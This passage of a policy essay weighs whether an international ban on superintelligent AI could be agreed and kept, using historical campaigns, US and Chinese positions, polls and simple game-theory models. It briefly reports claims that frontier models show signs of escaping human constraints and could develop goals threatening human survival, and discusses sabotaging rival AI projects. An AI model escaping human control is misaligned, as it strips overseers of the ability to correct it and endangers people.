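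A willing great power matters most, although this is partly a truism, since a treaty that limits great powers needs their consent. How they became willing is more informative. Meselson, Eisenhower's advisers and DuPont all argued that the restriction would suit the United States better than having none. Meselson argued that germ weapons helped poorer rivals, Eisenhower's advisers that a test ban would preserve an American lead, and DuPont that global rules on CFCs would also bind foreign competitors. The 2015 letter warned that cheap killing machines would spread everywhere, which is bad for almost everyone, but it offered the American and Russian armies no comparable advantage. Soares's argument from self-interest should be the strongest that any scientist has made to a government, provided the government believes him.

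Another problem is that treaties take years. Six years passed between Pauling's petition and the test ban, and 13 between the CFC paper and the Montreal Protocol. A treaty that took six years from the Statement on Superintelligence would arrive in late 2031. If the extrapolation in September's paper on an intelligence explosion is right, AI will by then have been carrying out months-long research projects for about three years.

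### The appeals that failed

This evidence relies heavily on appeals that people remember because they led to something. If failed campaigns had the same advantages just as often, the table above would not explain why some appeals succeeded. Finding out which advantages matter would require a list of every serious appeal by scientists, including the forgotten ones, and nobody has compiled one.

Several appeals by scientists have failed. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition never reached him. In 1992 some 1,700 scientists, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, published a warning about the destruction of the environment, which is now little known. In 2019 a group of leading geneticists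 called for a worldwide moratorium on making babies with edited genes. Many countries restrict the practice, but no worldwide treaty bans it.

The most relevant failure concerned the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government's senior atomic advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met to discuss whether to build the far more powerful weapon, which might not work. All eight members present advised against a crash programme. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that such a bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking every country to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because no country could finish the weapon without a test that others would detect.

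The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had a specific demand, excellent access to the government and a better way to verify compliance than anyone has for superintelligence. Truman went ahead with the bomb in January 1950, mainly because he was told that the Russians could build one too. The Americans tested their first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had one of similar design by 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, argued in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the Soviet program.

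## Would governments agree to it and keep to it?

Governments thinking about superintelligence have to guess what their rivals will do. So far, neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, has endorsed a ban. Both say that people must stay in control of AI, but they disagree about whether this requires international rules, and they are competing to lead the field.

### The United States

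On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that less than an hour earlier, António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing", citing a UN science panel that sees a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump said the people who now expect AI to kill everybody had made similar predictions about global warming. According to Roll Call, he added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead.

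Trump has been less consistent since then. President Xi Jinping urged safeguards when he visited the White House two days later, and Trump resisted them, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). But by the end of that week they had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

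Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders there that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) compares this remark with China's record of the meeting, which is short and adds little. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few results from the trip.

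The most definite result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The new understanding covers more kinds of weapon but is vaguer, and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

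Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The administration seems willing to discuss limits on what people may use AI for, but not limits on how capable it may become, such as a ban on superintelligence.

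### China

At both summits, Xi has asked for AI to stay under human control, but Chinese officials have not always welcomed Western warnings. In September, after a week of talk from American companies about AI destroying humanity, China dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She thinks Beijing worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart.

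On 16 November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

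But 青原 doesn't ask anybody to stop or slow down. The essay calls for safety red lines, along with room for industry to experiment. It defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI and opposes imposing a single model of regulation. That position is hard to reconcile with a treaty that puts foreign inspectors in every large data centre. The essay also criticises unilateral export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the UN. 青原 would see a ban drafted in Washington as another attempt to hold China back.

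The essay is also not necessarily government policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If a country's companies expect AI to become very useful but not to be able to overpower its makers, the country has little reason to give it up.

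### Britain and the 22

According to Aguirre's institute, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration on 21 September calling for people to stay in control of AI. This is a useful sign of concern, but Xi also asks for human control, and most of the companies promise it. The declaration would matter more if the countries said what they would do about a company that lost control of its AI.

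A ban has more support in Britain's Parliament than in its government. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. They asked him to back Alex Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government had already said that the bill was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

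Sobel had introduced his bill under a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech, and few such bills pass without the government's help. Its second reading, the first proper debate, was scheduled for Friday 13 November. MPs probably never reached it, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Burnham says Britain is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation, but he would be in a stronger position if he said what he wanted other countries to agree to.

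### The Sanders–Casar bill after the elections

Of the two bills, only the American one could bind the leading companies. The bill, from Sanders and Casar, would make it US international policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Its new AI department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call.

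This clause can't guarantee a treaty, because the president conducts negotiations with other countries and Congress can't make him conclude a treaty he doesn't want. A president who opposed a ban could send a junior official to ask the Chinese government about it, then report that it wasn't interested. The domestic ban and the export controls would have more effect, since neither needs another government's consent.

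When the two men unveiled the bill in September, it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for tighter rules, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

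In November the Democrats won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. They should find it easier to get hearings, and perhaps a vote in committee. The bill would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade some Republicans. It would also need the signature of the president, who says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

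Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. That is probably true of audits, incident reports and testing, but much less likely to be true of an outright ban, which most Democrats have not endorsed either. A treaty that needs the White House's support may well have to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029.

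### What the public wants

Polls suggest that voters are well ahead of their governments, though campaigners paid for several of them.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | American adults, part of a survey series with 3,500 responses | Whether to ban AI smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
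| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is provably safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Just over 3,000 American adults | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | About 80% in favour |

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for a ban, and the Sentience Institute studies people's moral concern for other minds, including artificial ones. Sponsors choose the wording of poll questions, and "smarter-than-human" sounds alarming to people who have never thought about it. The 64% also includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was safe, so it supports the Statement on Superintelligence better than it supports Tyson's unconditional ban.

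The Gallup poll is a useful check because Eric Schmidt, who opposes Soares, founded its sponsor. It didn't include a question about a ban, but in the same research about four in five Americans also thought it important that their country have more advanced AI than others. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead, and their president's speeches suggest he does too. Support would probably be much lower than 64% if pollsters asked whether America should stop even if China didn't.

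All of these polls predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so support may have grown. Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people can like today's products and still fear superintelligence. Still, a Chinese leader faces no visible public pressure for a ban, and the public could not vote him out for refusing one.

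### A game between two countries

Simple game theory helps explain why two governments might race even if both would prefer to stop. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence. If there is no danger, a country that races alone wins and gets a payoff of 4. If both stop, they get 3 each; if both race, they get 2 each; and a country that stops alone gets 1.

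Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival stops, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it would give each country little reason to trust the other's promise to stop.

Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe that costs each country 10, including one that had stopped. Call the probability of this *q* if one country races and *r* if both do. A country whose rival has stopped gets 3 by stopping too and 4 − 10*q* by racing, so it prefers to stop if *q* is greater than 0.1. The last column of the table uses *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25. (Two racers are a little more dangerous than one because each has less time to be careful.)

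| Choice | Payoffs without danger | Expected payoffs with danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.5 each |

With these numbers, each country does better by doing what the other does. If the other has stopped, a country gets 3 by stopping too and 2 by racing. If the other is racing, it gets −0.5 by racing too, which is slightly better than the −1 it gets by stopping alone. Both stopping and both racing are therefore stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up.

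In a stag hunt, the result depends on how much each government trusts the other to stop. If a government thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, from stopping and 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 0.5, from racing. Stopping is better if *p* is above one third. The next table shows the same calculation for other levels of danger, with *r* kept 5 percentage points above *q*.

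| Danger if one country races (*q*) | Confidence in the rival needed before stopping |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 71% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |

Whether a government stops or races depends mainly on its own estimate of *q*. A government with a high estimate needs little trust in its rival to stop, but one with a low estimate will race however much it trusts its rival, so a single sceptic is enough to spoil the agreement. Suppose Beijing puts *q* at 20% and Washington puts it at 2%. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this, so it races too, even though it expects to be worse off than if both had stopped.

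The payoffs are invented, and changing them changes the answer a lot. Someone who thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first wins everything should give the lone racer more than 4. If that payoff is 8, the danger has to exceed 50% before a government prefers to stop. If the payoff stays at 4 but a catastrophe subtracts 100 instead of 10, which seems more reasonable for human extinction, any danger above 1% is enough. The medians of 5% to 10% in the survey of AI researchers would then easily justify stopping, but they would not if a catastrophe subtracted only 10.

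Trump seems to think the danger is small, and he talks as though winning the race to superintelligence would bring enormous benefits. Either view could lead him to reject a ban. The Qiushi essay suggests that at least some people in Beijing rate the danger higher than the government used to admit. Evidence of the danger that both governments find convincing may do more for a treaty than clever drafting. A government that fully accepted Soares's argument would also see nothing to gain from winning, because he thinks the winner would die too.

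Real governments can also race a little, hide how fast they are going, or change their minds later. Companies do most of the racing, and they can lobby the governments that are supposed to restrain them. These complications mostly make it harder to stop, although an agreement is less frightening to join if a government can start racing again later.

### Would rivals cheat?

The most common objection to a treaty is that China, or the United States, would sign it and carry on in secret. In the game, a country gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed. Suppose that when a country is caught in time, its rival starts racing again too, so the cheater gets the payoff for both racing. A government that puts *q* at 5% and *r* at 10% gets 3 for complying, 3.5 for cheating successfully and 1 for being caught, so it will comply if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. A government that sees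 no danger will comply only if that chance is above 50%.

This makes verification look more useful than it does to people who demand near certainty. The 41% chance of finding one of five hidden clusters with 20 random visits would deter the first of these governments but not the second. But the calculation holds only if the rival finds out early enough to catch up, and an open breakout might take only weeks.

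Without a treaty, nothing stops a rival from racing openly and buying whatever it likes. A rival that cheated on a treaty would have to hide its chips and recruit quietly, which would surely slow it down. A country that complied would still be taking a risk, because it would have stopped its own work, so the treaty is worth joining only if a secret project would be slow enough for others to find it.

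### Who gives up a lead?

If the United States and China both stop, the American lead stays roughly where it is. Eisenhower's advisers made a similar point when they told him a nuclear test ban would favour the side that was ahead. Americans who oppose a ban often say it would surrender their lead, which is true if the United States stops alone. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would then catch up in about six months.

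This answer reassures Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse, because a ban would freeze China in second place in a technology it is spending heavily to master. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so a cap on advanced chips would preserve that gap as well. 青原 objects that a few rich countries own 87% of large models and that developing countries have little say in the rules, and many governments outside China would agree.

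The United States could offer something in return, such as more chips in monitored data centres for use by hospitals and weather forecasters, or guaranteed access to the AI that the treaty allows. It is currently restricting chip sales further. American officials could reasonably reply that they won't relax export controls before they have a treaty, just as Baruch wouldn't give up the bomb before there were inspectors. The two sides could agree that the United States would relax its controls in steps, with each shipment following an inspection.

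A freeze also becomes harder for the leading country to keep if it fears that its rival is secretly catching up. A government that is a year ahead may agree to stop, but with that fear it would become less sure of its lead and more tempted to resume every month. Treaties that let each side confirm the other's progress would help, though spies and rivals would also like that information.

### Would companies move abroad?

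Companies would certainly threaten to leave a country that banned superintelligence on its own. If Britain did so, Google DeepMind could move some researchers from London to California and continue the work there. The British would lose jobs and tax revenue, and the risk to them would hardly change. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object for much the same reason to an American pause without an international agreement.

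Leaving the United States would be harder. A company can move its staff and copy its model weights, but it would need another country with enough electricity, enough chips and a government willing to quarrel with Washington. The export controls in the bill by Sanders and Casar are meant to stop a company from taking its hardware with it or buying more. A company that left would probably also lose its largest market.

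The objection fails almost completely against a treaty that includes the United States, China and the main suppliers of chips. A small country could still try to attract laboratories, as some islands attract banks, but a company training a frontier model needs a power station, which is much harder to provide than the office and lawyers a bank needs.

### What smaller countries could do alone

Most governments aren't racing to build superintelligent AI, so they don't have to decide whether to stop. Aguirre wants each of them to license AI systems before development and before release, hold companies liable for harm and their executives criminally liable, and halt the most dangerous work within its borders. Companies that didn't meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market.

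The last measure has the most influence abroad. If losing European and Asian customers reduced the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3.5, a rival government would prefer to stop once *q* passed 5% instead of 10%. If it reduced that payoff below 3, even a government that saw no danger would prefer to stop, provided its rival did. But the boycott would have to last, even though customers would be giving up the best AI tools while competitors in other countries kept them. A sales ban also wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

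A few countries have more direct power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply equipment, processors and memory that no leading company can replace quickly. If they acted together and refused to supply developers who rejected inspections, they could slow down both superpowers. But all three would damage their own most successful companies. Taiwan and South Korea would also risk their security, because Taiwan depends on American protection and South Korea hosts American troops. The three countries are therefore more likely to help enforce a treaty that the large powers have agreed to than to pressure those powers into signing one.

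Smaller countries can also do the preparatory work. Britain could use its G20 presidency to ask for common definitions of a serious incident and a shared register of large data centres. Finland, Norway and the other countries that signed the September declaration could put their own data centres under inspection first, which would show whether inspection methods work and whether companies leave.

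### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments restrain one another without a treaty, through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by hacking the training run and if necessary by attacking the data centre. They think this already roughly describes the position of the great powers, because big data centres are so vulnerable. Deterrence doesn't require states to sign anything or trust one another. But each state has to know when a rival's project has gone too far, which brings back all the difficulties of defining superintelligence, without an agreed body to settle them. A project spread over many sites is hard to sabotage, and recursive self-improvement might leave little time to try. The attacked country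 may also retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. A threat of sabotage could make a treaty more credible, but on its own it seems more dangerous than the inspections it would replace.

### Keeping to it

An agreement has to survive changes of government after it is negotiated. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after making it, and the INF Treaty in 2019. If Washington and Beijing each had a 95% chance of staying in a superintelligence treaty in any given year, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that both were still in it after ten years. At 99% each, the chance would be 82%.

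New leaders may also estimate the danger differently. A president who thought *q* was 20% could sign the treaty in good faith, and a successor who thought it was 5% would see a chance to win. Whether the successor kept to the treaty would then depend on the chance of getting caught. A long period without accidents might persuade people that the danger was exaggerated, even if the treaty had prevented them.

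There would also be financial pressure against the ban. Companies with idle staff and thousands of chips would keep asking for exemptions, and investors would bet on the ban ending. A treaty would face less opposition if it left them profitable work on permitted AI. Governments could also agree that any country that withdrew would lose something it values, such as its supply of advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out.

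### Starting with transparency

Since neither Trump nor Xi is asking for a ban, people who want one have to consider what the two might accept first. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, suggests beginning with ways to monitor AI incidents, notify the other side and respond. The interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries should first agree on common limits for loss of control and malicious use, then bring in others. He thinks no country has much reason to slow down alone if another refuses to be bound. He also points out that both governments already have a starting point, since China's AI safety framework, revised in September, names loss of control as a risk.

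青原 would start with even less ambitious cooperation, on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because broad agreement is out of reach for now. This would probably be useful, but neither side would learn much about the other's most advanced AI. Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a more ambitious start, with "basic inspections and safety standards".

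A staged route might look like this:

1. Each government tells the other about serious incidents, using the channel they agreed on in September.
2. They settle what counts as an incident or a dangerous ability, and exchange lists of large data centres.
3. Inspectors from each side visit a few of the other's sites, and both report their largest training runs in advance.
4. Both accept a limit on training or on automated AI research, which they tighten on a timetable.
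5. They agree on a prohibition and invite everyone else to join.

The early stages raise *p*, because each government sees whether the other tells the truth about small things. They may also raise *q*, because an honest account of an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than a letter from scientists. A government that isn't convinced of the danger could accept the first two stages just to avoid a war over a misunderstanding.

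Drafters could reduce the remaining risk by having the treaty take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it. Neither would then have to stop alone, and other countries could sign in the meantime. But requiring particular countries to ratify can stall a treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't. A superintelligence treaty should probably require ratification only by the few countries that could build superintelligence.

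The main drawback of going step by step is that governments may stop halfway. After the 1963 test ban, the superpowers took another 11 years to agree even to limit the size of underground tests. Leaders could similarly point to an incident channel as their achievement when asked to do more. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the trade talks they left unfinished in Shenzhen will leave them less time for AI.
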